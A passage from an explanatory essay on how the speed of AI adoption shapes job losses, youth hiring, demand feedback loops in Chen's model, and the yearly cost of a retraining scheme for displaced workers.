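Young people could suffer in either case, because an employer that doesn't replace retired staff isn't hiring beginners. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) predicts that hiring freezes will appear before layoffs and be harder to notice, since statistics record lost jobs more readily than jobs that were never created. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these weren't strongly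 linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them.

Many economic models miss these differences because they compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted. They give the same result whether that adjustment takes five years or thirty. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises this approach. During the adjustment, workers who lose their jobs may spend months unemployed, lack the skills for the available vacancies, or have to accept lower pay.

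The speed of job loss also determines whether new kinds of work can keep up. If the economy creates enough new work for one million displaced people a year, everyone displaced in the thirty-year loss finds work fairly soon. In the five-year loss, the number of displaced people without work grows by one million a year, reaching five million by the end.

In Chen's model, job losses from fast AI adoption can reinforce themselves. People who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and automate more to cut costs. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly half to two-thirds of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could take over. Slow adoption gives new tasks and better institutions time to absorb the losses, but if adoption is fast enough, losses can grow faster than they can be absorbed unless the government steps in. Chen rightly calls this a stress test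 rather than a forecast, because the result depends on how quickly new tasks appear, which nobody can reliably measure in advance.

The speed of job losses would change how much governments spend on retraining each year, even if the total stayed the same. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, almost 72% of economists supported a retraining scheme that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for up to two years. If all 10 million displaced workers used it in full, it would cost $500 billion. If the job losses were spread over thirty years, about 670,000 people would be in the scheme at a time, at a cost of about $17 billion a year. If they happened over five years, the scheme would need places for four million people at once and about $100 billion a year. In the five-year case, if it took two years to pass the law and set up the courses, four million people would lose their jobs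 before the first course began.
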